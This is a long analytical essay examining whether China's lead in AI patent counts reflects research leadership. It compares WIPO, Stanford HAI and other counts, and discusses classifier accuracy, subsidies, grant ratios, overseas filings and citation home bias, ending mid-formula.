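# Do China's AI patent counts indicate research leadership?

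## What AI patent figures count, and how large China's lead is

Counting patents is a standard way to compare countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and China is far ahead by this measure. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, tracks patents on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and code. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) attributes about three quarters of the inventions published in 2024 and 2025 to inventors in China. People often cite figures like this as evidence that China leads AI research.

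Research leadership means producing the results, methods and systems that others build on or cannot yet match, which is different from producing the most output. A country could file more patents than the rest of the world combined because it is ahead, or while mostly adapting other people's ideas. A patent count can't distinguish these cases by itself, but knowing what was counted helps a good deal.

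### From filing to grant

A patent gives its owner the legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from filing, and only in the territory of the office that granted it. The inventor or company files an application that describes the invention and sets out, in numbered claims, what the right should cover. The office typically publishes the application about 18 months after filing, but an examiner can take years to check whether the invention is new and more than an obvious step before granting or refusing the patent. A published application therefore shows only that someone applied for a patent. How often Chinese applications are granted, and how far subsidies explain the number filed, are separate questions.

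China issues two kinds of rights that are often loosely called patents. An invention patent is fully examined and corresponds to what the US calls a utility patent. A utility model is a shorter-term, lightly examined right for smaller improvements. Utility models don't inflate the AI numbers in two of the main counts. WIPO's *Patent Landscape Report*, the 2024 study behind the best-known figures, generally excludes them. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts only invention patents from the Chinese office (CNIPA) and only utility patents from the American one (USPTO).

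A patent applies in only one territory, so a company that wants protection in China, the US and Japan has to file three times. Analysts group all filings for the same invention, in any country, into a patent family. WIPO counts each family once, under the year in which its first filing appeared. A family is therefore the closest thing in the data to a single invention, although WIPO doesn't check whether any office granted a patent for it.

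### WIPO's headline numbers

WIPO surveyed all AI patents in 2019 and generative AI patents in 2024. It found 54,000 generative AI patent families from 2014 to 2023, more than a quarter of them from 2023 alone. Inventors in China accounted for 38,210 and inventors in the US for 6,276, a ratio of 6.1 to 1. South Korea had 4,155, Japan 3,409 and India 1,350. WIPO also found that China had published more of these patents than all other countries combined in every year since 2017.

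The 2026 update added 18,862 patent families for 2024 and 37,808 for 2025. Together, the two years had more families than the previous ten. Over 43,000 came from inventors in China, about 76% of the total, up from 71% in the previous decade. The percentage is slightly imprecise because WIPO credits a family with inventors in two countries to both. US output grew faster, from about 1,185 families in 2023 to over 4,380 in 2025, or 92% a year compared with China's 64%. The absolute gap still widened because the US started from a much lower base.

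The 76% is China's share of generative AI patents, not of AI patents in general. Generative AI made up only 8.7% of the more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025. Because applications are published after an 18-month delay, the 2025 figures mostly cover applications filed from mid-2023 to mid-2024.

### Three counts, three ratios

Two other recent counts cover AI as a whole and include only granted patents. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual data survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, reports 97,990 Chinese and 15,920 American grants for 2024. (Its text gives the American figure as 15,290, apparently by mistake, since the chart and the stated 12.1% share both fit 15,920.) Fang and colleagues count nearly twice as many Chinese grants and three times as many American ones for 2023 as the Stanford report does for 2024.

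| Count | Unit | How it assigns a country | China | US | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO, 2014–2023 | Published generative AI families | Inventor's location | 38,210 | 6,276 | 6.1 to 1 |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | Granted AI families | Office of earliest grant | 97,990 | 15,920 | 6.2 to 1 |
| Fang and colleagues, 2023 | Granted AI patents | Granting office | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 to 1 |

These three ratios measure different things, and much of the difference between them comes from what counts as American. WIPO uses the inventor's address, or the country of first filing if a document gives no address. Fang and colleagues use the patent office, so a patent that the USPTO grants to a Korean company counts for the US. The effect is not small, since Samsung, Canon, Sony, Toshiba and Fujitsu are among the leading holders in their American data. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence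 patent applications* (2025) also counts by office and warns that many US filings come from inventors elsewhere.

Stanford HAI also counts patents by the office that granted them, yet its China-to-US ratio is far higher than Fang and colleagues'. One likely reason is that it counts each patent family once, at the office that granted it first. For example, a Japanese invention patented in Japan in 2021 and in the US in 2023 adds one to the American total in Fang and colleagues' count but nothing to Stanford HAI's. Foreign companies that patent at home first and in the US later therefore raise only Fang and colleagues' American total.

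The counts also define AI differently, so even their worldwide totals vary widely. Fang and colleagues label about a fifth of all patents as AI, and their figure for China alone exceeds Stanford HAI's worldwide total for the following year, 131,121. The patent data company IFI CLAIMS is stricter still. Its *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) puts worldwide AI grants in 2025 at 107,279. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) relays the company's figure of 209,518 applications for 2025, of which 23% concern generative AI. WIPO, working partly from the same company's data, counts twice as many AI patent families for that year and puts the generative share at 8.7%.

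The broad definition in Fang and colleagues' paper shows, as the narrower ones do not, that China's lead over the US in AI patents is about the same as its lead in patents of every kind. In 2023 China granted 3.8 times as many AI patents as the US and 3.9 times as many patents overall (895,488 to 227,499). AI made up 20.5% of all Chinese grants and 21.2% of American ones.

Even 3.8 to 1 may be too high. The American total of 227,499 for 2023 looks low beside the 324,064 US patents granted in 2024, an IFI CLAIMS figure cited in Digital Science's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026). A 40% rise in one year is hard to believe, so the paper's US data for 2023 are probably incomplete. If AI patents also made up 21.2% of the larger total, the US would have nearly 69,000 AI grants and the ratio would fall to about 2.7 to 1.

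China's lead also depends on the period covered and on whether grants are counted per person. Fang and colleagues find that China overtook the US in yearly AI grants in 2020, but their totals for 2010 to 2023 are nearly equal, at 659,504 for the US and 651,629 for China. For 2024, Stanford HAI reports 7.0 AI grants per 100,000 people in China and 4.7 in the US, a lead of 1.5 to 1, with South Korea ahead of both at 14.3.

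China leads the US in all the recent yearly totals, whichever definition of an AI patent they use. But the size of the lead depends on the unit, year and definition. "Six times as many" and "less than three times as many" are both defensible, and a multiple given without those details means very little.

### How a patent becomes an AI patent

Neither the USPTO nor CNIPA has an official category for AI, so anyone counting AI patents has to decide which ones qualify. One approach combines keywords with classification codes, the technical labels that patent offices attach to applications. Stanford HAI machine-translates non-English titles and abstracts, searches them all for terms from an AI dictionary, and adds patents that carry codes from a curated list. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* also pairs codes with a vocabulary of AI terms. The method is transparent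 and easy to update, but a search for "neural network" finds both patents that improve neural networks and patents that just use one in a product such as a washing machine.

The alternative is to train a classifier. People label some patents by hand as AI or not AI, a language model learns from those examples, and researchers run it over millions of unlabelled patents. They judge the classifier by its precision (the share of flagged patents that are about AI) and its recall (the share of AI patents that it flags).

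Fang and colleagues calculate that the USPTO's own AI Patent Dataset has only 40.5% precision and 37.5% recall. On those figures, about three in five of the patents it flags aren't AI patents, and it misses more than three in five of those that are. Its reported accuracy is still about 87% because most patents in the sample have nothing to do with AI. If more than 80% are non-AI, labeling every patent "not AI" would be right more than 80% of the time.

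Fang and colleagues retrained a newer language model, one that already specialized in patent texts, on the same hand-labelled examples. It reached 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall on the fifth of the examples they had held back for testing. That is a large improvement, but the score applies to a set of chosen examples, and real patents come in different proportions. If a classifier wrongly flagged 3% of non-AI patents, its precision would fall only slightly on a test set with equal numbers of each kind, but it would produce about 21,000 false positives among the roughly 700,000 Chinese grants of 2023 that the paper counts as non-AI. The largest subfield in their data, "planning", takes in about 14% of all patents, AI and non-AI together, so it is much broader than the chatbots some readers may associate with "AI patent".

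Fang and colleagues tested in two ways whether a classifier trained on American patents works on Chinese ones. Language was not a problem, because the Chinese records come with standardized English abstracts and claims. The first test used citations to earlier patents. For Chinese patents with and without the AI label, they took the share of citations to American patents that went to AI patents, and divided it by the share of AI patents in the American pool. A result above 1 means more citations than chance would produce. Patents with the AI label scored well above those without it, and several times higher in machine learning, speech and language processing. The second test compared vocabulary, giving little weight to words that are common in non-AI patents. Chinese AI patents again resembled American AI patents much more closely than other Chinese patents did.

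Both checks support the labels on average, but neither gives a precision or recall figure for China. Measuring those would take a hand-labelled sample of Chinese patents. The 97.0% was measured on the American test set, so it can't be quoted for the 183,302.

For generative AI the labelling problem is worse, because the patent classification system had no proper category for it when WIPO did its 2024 study. WIPO first searched broadly, using keywords, classification codes and about a hundred written prompts on topics ranging from protein design to tattoos and tax documents. It then filtered the results with a classifier built on BERT, an older Google language model suited to sorting text, which it had trained on generative AI patents and on near misses from other parts of machine learning. A test on a sample gave a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.9. If those figures are right, about 43,000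 of the 54,000 patent families found concern generative AI, and the classifier missed nearly 5,000 more, which puts the true number near 48,000. If the errors affect Chinese and American patents equally, the six-to-one ratio holds. If Chinese applicants were quicker to use fashionable AI terms to describe ordinary software, the ratio would shrink somewhat.

### What was in the generative AI pile

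Few of the generative AI patents from 2014 to 2023 were identified as covering large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. WIPO's *Patent Landscape Report* found about 1,300 such families, or about 2% of the 54,000. The largest group, with about 9,700 families, covered generative adversarial networks, an older method in which one neural network produces synthetic images, another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the competition improves both. These counts are partial because many families fit no single model type. The six-to-one ratio is therefore very weak evidence of who was ahead on language models.

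The mix then changed quickly. In 2023, WIPO counted 2,370 new patent families on adversarial networks and 881 on language models. By 2025, there were 5,245 on adversarial networks and over 14,100 on language models, with language models making up more than a third of that year's generative AI total. Critics who dismiss China's numbers as outdated image-generation technology are relying on old data.

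Some of that sixteenfold rise probably reflects how patents are worded, though. The search string for adversarial networks that WIPO published in 2024 covers only the title, abstract and claims, while the one for language models also covers the full description, which runs to many pages and often lists every technique that might help. A patent on factory inspection that mentions a language model once, as an optional way to write up the results, is therefore more likely to be counted, provided it carries a suitable code and gets past the classifier. WIPO also suspects that applicants have begun to write "large language model" where they would once have used the broader technical term "autoregressive model".

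Even a correctly labelled AI patent may involve little AI research. Stanford HAI gives the example of a Chinese patent from 2022, CN111431996A, on a method for dividing computing resources among the services that run on a cluster of servers. A machine-learning model uses past and current traffic, along with processor, memory and network use, to predict how much each service will need, so that engineers don't have to write the rules by hand. This is useful engineering that could save a company money, and it has the same weight in a patent count as a new way to train models. The same is true of the American patents that Stanford HAI sets beside it, one on maps that forecast where natural hazards will hit infrastructure and one on a headset display.

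## From filings to granted patents: subsidies, grant rates and value

China's lead in AI patents is about the same as its lead in patents overall, so anything that inflates Chinese patenting in general probably inflates the AI figures too. Chinese applicants have long had reasons to file that have little to do with research.

### Why filings can grow faster than research

For many years, various levels of the Chinese government paid people and companies to file patents. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data*, a June 2026 article on a specialist blog, adds that government plans and institutional evaluations contained patent targets. Firms and local governments often earned rewards for meeting these targets, according to Rice Business, a publication of Rice University's business school.

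Universities have their own incentives to patent. A patent can help an academic win promotion or funding, a student meet the requirements for a graduate degree, and a university climb the rankings. This matters for AI because five of the ten largest holders of Chinese AI patents in Fang and colleagues' data are universities, while all ten of the largest American holders are companies.

Companies can use patents to qualify for official high-tech status, which they have to renew every three years. The American Bar Association's magazine Landslide (2022) reports that the incentives extended to high school graduates, who could use a granted patent to apply to university through a separate route and skip the very competitive entrance exam.

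There is decent evidence that these incentives changed what people filed. *What Can Explain the Chinese Patent Explosion?*, by Eberhardt and Helmers, matches patent applications to census data on 374,000 manufacturing firms for the early 2000s. A small number of information and communication technology firms did most of the patenting, and part of their increase came from spending more on research. But the paper attributes the surge at the Chinese patent office mainly to other factors, including subsidies.

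Dang and Motohashi (2015), in *Patent statistics*, found that subsidies for filing fees encouraged low-quality applications and lowered the grant rate. Rewards for granted patents raised the grant rate, but they also brought in patents with narrower claims. A narrow claim overlaps with less earlier work, so it is easier to get past an examiner, but it is also easier for a competitor to design around. A rising grant rate can therefore be a product of subsidies. In a survey of patent holders summarized by Policy Forum, Chinese patents were worth less where non-commercial policy incentives were stronger.

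All this evidence covers patents in all fields, not just AI, and much of it predates the AI boom. It shows that the incentives worked, but not what share of today's AI filings depends on them.

### Did the subsidies end?

China announced that it would end subsidies for patent applications by 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Does China Really Dominate Global Innovation?* China IPR now describes the subsidies mostly in the past tense but gives no end date, and it's unclear whether every local government has stopped paying. Grants of utility models, which the main AI counts leave out, have dropped sharply. Managing IP's *China patent data hints at quality focus, but issues remain* interprets this as a sign that CNIPA is putting quality first, though bad-faith filings remain a problem.

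The latest AI figures come too early to show what happens without subsidies, since applicants filed most of the patents in WIPO's 2025 count before the deadline for ending them. Still, Chinese generative AI patenting grew fast from 2023 to 2025, when China was supposed to be phasing out the subsidies, and American patenting grew even faster without China's incentives. This suggests that worldwide excitement about generative AI drove much of the recent growth. Subsidies explain China's high number of patent filings in general better than they explain the surge since ChatGPT.

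### The trouble with "only 32% are granted"

The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay gives a "grant ratio" of 32% for Chinese AI patents and 55% for all Chinese patents in 2023, compared with 70% in Japan and 77% in Canada. It attributes the 32% to an April 2024 data release from China's industry ministry but doesn't explain how the ministry calculated it. Until that is known, the 32% shouldn't be quoted as a grant rate, including to support the common criticism that China's patent office grants few of the AI applications it receives.

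The 55% figure is easier to reconstruct. Xinhua's *China owns 378,000 AI patents, rising faster than global average* (2024) reports that 406,000 invention patents were granted in the core digital industries in 2023, 45% of the total. That implies about 900,000 grants in all fields. CNIPA received 1.68 million applications that year, excluding utility models, according to WIPO's *Patents Highlights*. Dividing grants by applications gives 54%, so the 55% is almost certainly the number of grants issued in 2023 divided by the number of applications received that year.

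The US granted 324,064 patents in 2024, which is 54% of the 598,085 applications it received in 2023. A similar calculation gives 55% for China, so China does no worse than the US by this measure.

More seriously, the grants and applications in a same-year ratio are mostly for different inventions. Suppose an office eventually grants 60% of applications, always after two years, and filings grow 30% a year. It receives 100,000 applications in the first year, 130,000 in the second and 169,000 in the third. In the third year it grants 60,000 patents, all from the first year's applications. The same-year ratio is then 60,000 divided by 169,000, or 36%, although the true grant rate is still 60%.

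In general, the same-year ratio equals the true grant rate divided by (1 + *r*)^*w*, where *r* is the yearly growth in filings and *w* is the wait in years. With the same 60% grant rate and two-year wait, different growth rates give very different ratios:

| Yearly change in filings | Same-year ratio |
|---|---|
| Down 25% | 107% |
| No change | 60% |
| Up 30% | 36% |
| Doubling | 15% |

Growth in filings barely affects the 55% for all Chinese patents, because total filings rose only 3.6% in 2023, but it could affect the 32% for AI patents a lot. If the 32% is a same-year ratio, and AI filings were growing 30% a year with a two-year wait for a grant, the true grant rate would be about 54%, close to the figure for Chinese patents overall. The true rate could also just be low, and we can't tell which is the case from this figure alone.

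The ratio can also rise sharply when a patent office processes applications faster. Xinhua's *China maintains growth in number of invention patents* (2024) reports that invention grants rose 43% in the first four months of 2024 from a year earlier. If that pace had lasted all year and applications had stayed flat, China's ratio would have risen from 54% to 77%, matching Canada's, without any improvement in the inventions.

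Newer figures have the same flaw. Tech Monitor published AI patent data from the company GlobalData for the 12 months to May 2026, with ratios of 0.414 for China, 0.787 for the US, 1.042 for South Korea and 1.098 for Taiwan. Tech Monitor defines the ratio as the share of applications that are granted, but no office can grant more than 100% of its applications. South Korea and Taiwan are above 1 because grants from earlier filings are outpacing new applications, as Tech Monitor explains later in the article.

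Growth is a weaker explanation for China's figure here, though. Worldwide AI patent publications rose only 2.7% over those 12 months, so unless Chinese filings grew much faster than that, then or shortly before, growth alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.414 and 0.787. China may have a lower grant rate, a longer queue or both. Measuring the true grant rate would require tracking one year's applications until the office had decided all of them, and many applications from the generative AI boom are still pending.

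### China still leads in grants

Whatever the true rate is, China still leads in grants, but by less than in filings. GlobalData counts 264,843 Chinese publications and 71,630 American ones, a lead of 3.7 to 1. Multiplying each by its grant ratio gives roughly 110,000 Chinese grants and 56,000 American ones, or 1.9 to 1. China's lead is much larger in the grant counts from Stanford HAI and from Fang and colleagues.

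If half of the Chinese AI patents that Fang and colleagues count for 2023 were worthless, and every American one was sound, China would still have nearly twice as many as the US. Even if their American total is too low and the true one is nearly 69,000, more than 60% of the Chinese patents would have to be worthless before the US drew level. Eliminating China's lead in numbers would take a much larger discount than any of the subsidy studies supports.

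The evidence is mixed on whether a Chinese grant means as much as an American one. Fang and colleagues rely on earlier research that found the two offices' examination standards broadly comparable. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2024) cites work arguing that heavy workloads and low pay may make Chinese examination worse. Its own data suggest that a Chinese grant carries some information. Among invention applications from 2010, those that later patents cited within seven years were about 16 percentage points more likely to be granted, and those with a related US filing were about 30 points more likely.

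### Has the average patent become less important?

Boeing and colleagues tried to distinguish breakthroughs from minor tweaks by using a language model to analyze the text of all invention patent applications at the Chinese patent office from 1985 to 2019.

In the 2024 version, the model turned each patent's abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for abstracts about similar things. For each patent, the researchers calculated its average similarity to patents filed in the same broad technology area over the next three years, and subtracted its average similarity to those filed in the previous three. A high score means that the patent resembled later patents more than earlier ones, which is roughly what one would expect of an influential invention.

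On this measure, average importance fell 24.7% a year from 2002 to 2010 and then rose 27.7% a year from 2010 to 2015. These are changes in an index of text similarity, not in economic value. The declining importance of overseas applicants' patents drove much of the fall, and private Chinese firms drove much of the recovery.

The recovery disappeared when the researchers changed their method. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes the revised study, treats each technology field as having a center that moves as new patents arrive. A patent scores well if it helps explain the direction of that movement after accounting for all the other patents that might explain it, including American patents and those in other fields. Under the new method, average importance falls steadily among patents with positive scores.

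They give two reasons for the decline. The center of each field moved more slowly over time, so there was less movement for any patent to explain. The fields also became more crowded. The average patent in 2005 shared its technology class and year with around 100 others, and that number grew about sevenfold by 2019. Crowding makes the decline less damning, because if seven good patents appear where there used to be one, each will look less important even if none is worse.

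The number of breakthrough patents is more useful for judging leadership. Boeing and colleagues define these as patents that score above a fixed threshold, such as the top 1% across the whole period. China's yearly number rose throughout, but much more slowly than its total filings. Growth in breakthrough patents slowed from 15–20% a year around 2000 to a third or a quarter of that by the end of the period, or very roughly 4–7%.

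It is unclear how far this result applies to AI. The data cover every field and stop before the generative AI surge. The researchers also note that some of the decline in innovativeness reflects a global trend. The direction of change after 2010 depended on which of two reasonable methods they used, so that part of the result deserves little weight.

*Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2026), however, found no decline in the quality of Chinese patents relative to American ones as Chinese patenting rose. It used four text-based measures of quality and covered only technologies that the US Department of Defense considers critical. The two results are compatible, because Chinese patents could have become less important on average across all fields but not in the critical ones, or American patents could have declined as well.

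### What investors and other firms reveal

Fang and colleagues tested the subsidy explanation more directly, using stock prices. They reasoned that if companies took out AI patents mainly to collect subsidies, investors should barely react to the patents.

Fang and colleagues estimated what investors think a patent is worth, using a method that Leonid Kogan and colleagues published in 2017. The method compares the firm's stock return in the days around the patent's grant with the return expected from the wider market, then scales the difference, called the abnormal return, by the firm's market value. Fang and colleagues used Kogan's published estimates for US patents and applied the same approach to Chinese listed firms.

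In both China and the US, AI patents in all seven subfields were worth more on average than non-AI patents. China's premiums were largest in language processing, knowledge processing and vision. Average patent values were lower in China than in the US, which Fang and colleagues attribute to differences in market size and capitalization.

This is real evidence against the view that Chinese AI patents are all junk, but it has several weaknesses:

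- Only listed firms have stock prices. The method can't value patents held by universities, unlisted startups or individuals, and the pressure to patent for promotions and degrees falls on universities. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary of the paper, extends the premium to university patents, which the method can't support.
- The premium compares Chinese AI patents with other Chinese patents. If subsidies dragged down the value of Chinese patents in general, AI patents could beat that average and still fall well short of American ones.
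- Because the method scales returns by the firm's market value, patents held by giants such as Tencent get high values. Some of the premium may come from who owns AI patents.
- Investors may value the incentive itself. If a patent helps a company keep its high-tech status and the tax benefits that come with it, the stock could rise however trivial the invention.

For patents whose owners have no stock price, Fang and colleagues used citations within China. They divided the share of private firms' citations that went to each type of owner by that type's share of all patents, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. For AI patents, the scores were 0.467 for citations to other private firms, 0.321 for those to state-owned enterprises and 0.212 for those to universities and research institutes. The last two add up to 0.533, and they conclude that private firms are more likely to build on state-sector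 inventions than on those of other private firms.

That conclusion is wrong because it compares two groups with one. The scores already adjust for group size, so private firms that cited all three groups evenly would score 0.333 for each, or 0.667 for state firms and institutions together. The actual combined score is lower, at 0.533. Relative to how many patents each group holds, private firms cite one another about 1.5 times as often as they cite state-owned enterprises and 2.2 times as often as they cite universities and institutes.

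A more modest version of the claim still holds. State-owned enterprises score 0.321, very close to the even score, so private firms don't treat those enterprises' AI patents as worthless. In Boeing and colleagues' 2025 summary, patents from state-owned enterprises also scored higher on importance than private firms' patents in almost all years. The doubts are strongest for university patents.

Domestic citations are an unreliable measure of patent quality. The 2024 version of Boeing and colleagues' study cites earlier research that found foreign citations tracked Chinese research and development, but citations from other Chinese patents didn't.

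### CNIPA's "high-value" patents

Chinese officials answer doubts about patent quality by counting "high-value" invention patents. Xinhua's Russian-language report *В Китае доля действующих патентов на изобретения в сфере информационных технологий* (2026) puts the total at 2.36 million at the end of June 2026, or 16.8 for every 10,000 people. A patent can qualify if it has a patent-family member abroad, has stayed in force for more than ten years, or has won a national science or patent award. It can also qualify just by belonging to a strategic emerging industry, and more than 70% of the high-value patents are in these industries.

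AI falls under next-generation information technology, one of China's strategic emerging industries. A Chinese AI patent in force can therefore count as high-value because of its field alone, even if nobody has used or cited it. The label reflects what the government considers important and doesn't help separate good AI patents from bad ones.

CNIPA's "industrialization rate", which is meant to show the share of patents that end up in production, is more informative. In 2023 it was 39.6% for all invention patents and 51.3% for those held by companies, according to China Daily's *China’s Industrialization Rate of Patents for Inventions Improves* (2024). Because the company rate is above the average, the combined rate for all other patent holders, including universities, must be below 39.6%. These figures cover all fields, so they give only a rough idea of what happens to AI patents.

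Renewals would be a better test, since owners generally have to keep paying fees and have little reason to do so for a useless patent. Xinhua reported in 2024 that 378,000 Chinese AI patents were in force at the end of 2023, up more than 40% in a year, but that growth mostly reflects new grants. Dividing 378,000 by the 651,629 grants since 2010 that Fang and colleagues count would not give a survival rate, because the two sources define AI differently. Most Chinese AI patents are also less than ten years old, so renewals won't show for some time how many their owners think are worth keeping.

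## Overseas filings and citations as tests of influence

Overseas filings are an earlier sign than renewals of how much owners value their inventions, and citations give some idea of whether others have built on those inventions.

### Why a filing abroad counts for more

Applicants who file abroad have to pay for translation, foreign lawyers and a second set of fees, which makes little sense if the aim is a promotion or a local bonus. China IPR gives two more reasons to take overseas filings seriously. If a foreign office also grants the patent, a second set of examiners has accepted the invention under different standards and using different records of earlier work. Chinese subsidies also mainly encouraged domestic filings, so they distort overseas ones less.

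Analysts usually count international patent families, meaning families published in two or more jurisdictions. Publication doesn't require a grant, so a family can qualify before any foreign examiner has looked at it. In that case only the arguments about cost and subsidies apply. Overseas filings aren't always sound, either. China IPR reports that by 2025 the USPTO had found falsified signatures and similar irregularities affecting more than 3,900 applications, a small fraction of the filings from China.

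A stricter measure counts only triadic patents, which applicants file in the US, Europe and Japan. *Are Patents Indicative of Chinese Innovation?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists 5,897 of these for China in 2020, 13,040 for the US and 17,469 for Japan. But the test is harder for Chinese applicants because all three offices are foreign to them, while American and Japanese applicants have to file at only two foreign offices.

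China does much better on applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, a system that makes it easier to seek patents in many countries later. It has been the largest filer since 2019, with 69,604 applications in 2021. But an application only secures a filing date, and the applicant still has to get a patent from each office. Both measures cover all fields, not just AI.

### How many Chinese AI patents go abroad

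According to WIPO, about 9% of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 were international (3,297 of 37,808), down from about 14% in 2023 (1,931 of roughly 14,000). The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the inventions got worse, because applicants often file at home first and add other countries later. Applicants with 2023 families had two more years to do this before WIPO drew its data in March 2026.

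WIPO attributes the low share partly to Chinese applicants filing mostly at home, but its 2026 update doesn't break down international families by country. A rough calculation suggests that Chinese filings explain only part of the low share. If inventors in China had 76% of the families in 2025, as they did for 2024 and 2025 together, about 9,000 families came from elsewhere. Even if all 3,297 international families were among them, nearly two thirds of the non-Chinese families would have appeared in only one jurisdiction.

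The press often cites a figure of 2,926 for China's overseas generative AI patent filings, which is an estimate rather than a count. It comes from Al Jazeera's *China wrestles with ‘quantity over quality’ in generative AI patents*, published in August 2024. Alex He, of the Canadian think tank CIGI, based the estimate on China's traditionally low rate of overseas filing. It equals 7.7% of the 38,210 Chinese patent families in WIPO's 2024 study.

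BusinessDay similarly writes that only 7.3% of China's generative AI filings were international. That is exactly the share CSIS gives for Chinese patent applications in all fields in 2021, so it is probably the all-fields figure relabeled as one for generative AI. Neither number can show whether Chinese AI patents are filed abroad more or less often than other Chinese patents, because both seem to be based on the assumption that the rates are the same.

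The general rate also isn't comparable with WIPO's 9%. CSIS gives overseas shares of 48.6% for the US and 46.1% for Japan, but these are shares of applications, and one invention can produce several. Suppose a company files 100 inventions at home and also files 20 of them in each of four other countries. It makes 180 applications, 80 of them abroad, so its overseas share is 44% if you count applications and 20% if you count inventions.

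Chinese applicants file a small share of their applications overseas, but the absolute number is large. According to China IPR, they filed 49,740 invention patent applications in the US in 2023, about 3% of their domestic total, while American applicants filed 40,380 in China. These figures again cover all fields, but they suggest that Chinese applicants consider at least some of their inventions worth protecting abroad.

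The other objection is that a company has little reason to patent where it doesn't sell. State Grid, the Chinese electricity utility, holds 1,144 generative AI patent families in WIPO's data. A better way to predict faults in the Chinese grid could be valuable to State Grid without being worth patenting in the United States. He thinks Ping An, Baidu and ByteDance develop AI mainly for the Chinese market, whereas Huawei, ZTE and Vivo file abroad because they already do business there.

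An overseas filing is decent evidence that the owner values an invention, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the invention is poor. The best test would compare Chinese and American companies that sell in the same foreign markets, and allow several years for both groups' patents to be filed abroad.

### Who gets the citations

Citations look less favorable to China. Stanford HAI finds that American patents received 51.91% of all forward citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents 29.81%. Japan had 6.86%, South Korea 4.79% and Europe 4.17%. The chart gives percentages on only one of its two sides, "citing" and "cited", but the text treats them as citations received.

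*Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents worldwide, also finds that China leads in patent counts and the US in citation impact.

Stanford HAI contrasts America's 51.91% share of citations with its 12.1% share of patents, which makes American patents look 4.3 times as influential as their numbers would suggest. But the 12.1% is for 2024 alone, while the cited patents span 15 years. The US share of grants was much higher earlier, peaking at 42.8% in 2015.

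The report doesn't give a US share for the whole period, but we can estimate it if we assume that worldwide grants grew at a steady rate from 2010 to 2023, and that the US share was about 40% before 2015 and then fell by the same number of points each year. On those assumptions, the US had about 22% of all AI grants from 2010 to 2024. Its share of citations would then be 2.4 times its share of patents, which is still a large advantage but little more than half the advantage the mismatched figures imply.

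A similar estimate gives China about 55% of the grants, so the average American patent received roughly four times as many citations as the average Chinese one. The counts from Fang and colleagues suggest a smaller gap. They show the two countries with almost equal numbers of AI grants from 2010 to 2023, and dividing Stanford HAI's citations by those numbers would make the American average only 1.7 times the Chinese one. That ratio is probably too low, because many patents that Fang and colleagues count as American are counted as Japanese or South Korean in Stanford HAI's data.

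The press sometimes reports a much larger gap. Buntz (2024), in *Quality vs. quantity*, reports an average of 13.18 citations for American AI patents and 1.90 for Chinese ones. His data cover only roughly the first ten months of 2024. An average of 13 citations is surprisingly high for such new patents, since Stanford HAI finds that most AI patents take two to three years to receive their first citation. Published applications can be cited before they are granted, which may partly explain the high average, but Buntz doesn't say how he counted citations.

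Patent age is also a problem for Stanford HAI's citation shares. A patent from 2015 had nine years to collect citations by 2024, while one from 2023 had a year, and American patents are older on average. The uncited rates handle age better because they compare patents at the same number of years after publication. After ten years, 19% of American AI patents remain uncited, compared with 32% of Japanese, 35% of European, 42% of South Korean and 44% of Chinese ones. China's rate is close to that of South Korea, which has the most AI patents per person, and the US is the outlier.

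### Why American patents collect more citations

Part of the American advantage in citations comes from a legal rule. Applicants for a US patent must tell the USPTO about any relevant earlier work they know of, and courts can refuse to enforce a patent whose owner deliberately hid some. Applicants therefore list many references to protect themselves. Chinese applicants face less pressure to do this, so examiners supply more of the references and the lists are usually shorter.

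Long reference lists favor American patents because patents mostly cite earlier patents from their own country, a pattern known as home bias. Examiners know their own office's records best, competitors are often local, and companies cite their own earlier work. China IPR considers these self-citations weaker evidence of influence than citations from unrelated companies.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Countries A and B each have 100 equally good patents. Each of A's patents cites 20 others, and each of B's cites 5. In both countries, 80% of these citations go to domestic patents.

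| | To A's patents | To B's patents | Total made |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A's patents | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| From B's patents | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total received | 1,700 | 800 | 2,500 |

Country A receives 68% of all citations without being any better at inventing.

The uncited rates have the same weakness. A's patents receive an average of 17 citations each, about 2.1 times the 8 that B's receive. If citations landed on patents at random, an average of 1.66 per patent would leave 19% uncited, and an average of 0.82 would leave 44%. So a twofold difference in average citations could produce the gap in uncited rates between the US and China. This is only a rough check, because real citations cluster on a few patents, but it shows that long reference lists and home bias could create a gap of this size even between equally good patents. How much of the real gap they create depends on how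 long the lists are, which Stanford HAI doesn't report alongside its citation shares.

One remedy is to give less weight to citations from long lists. NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, does this in *Highly cited patents granted in artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy*, which also adjusts for a patent's age and technology area. Science-Metrix's *Patent and trademark indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026) describes the method as a "citing-side approach". A simple version in the example above would count each citation from A as a twentieth and each one from B as a fifth. Both countries would then total 100, so A would no longer lead.

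This simple version still fails if one country has many more patents than the other. Suppose B had 400 patents instead of 100, and patents in both countries still made a fifth of their citations abroad. A's patents would then receive a weighted average of 1.6 citations each and B's only 0.85, because a fifth of the citations from B's larger set of patents would go to A's smaller set. China's lead in volume alone could therefore make American patents look more influential.

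### Who cites whom across the border

Fang and colleagues use a measure that allows for the number of patents available to cite. For a given year, they calculate

*p* = (*F* / *X*) ÷ (*D* / *Y*)

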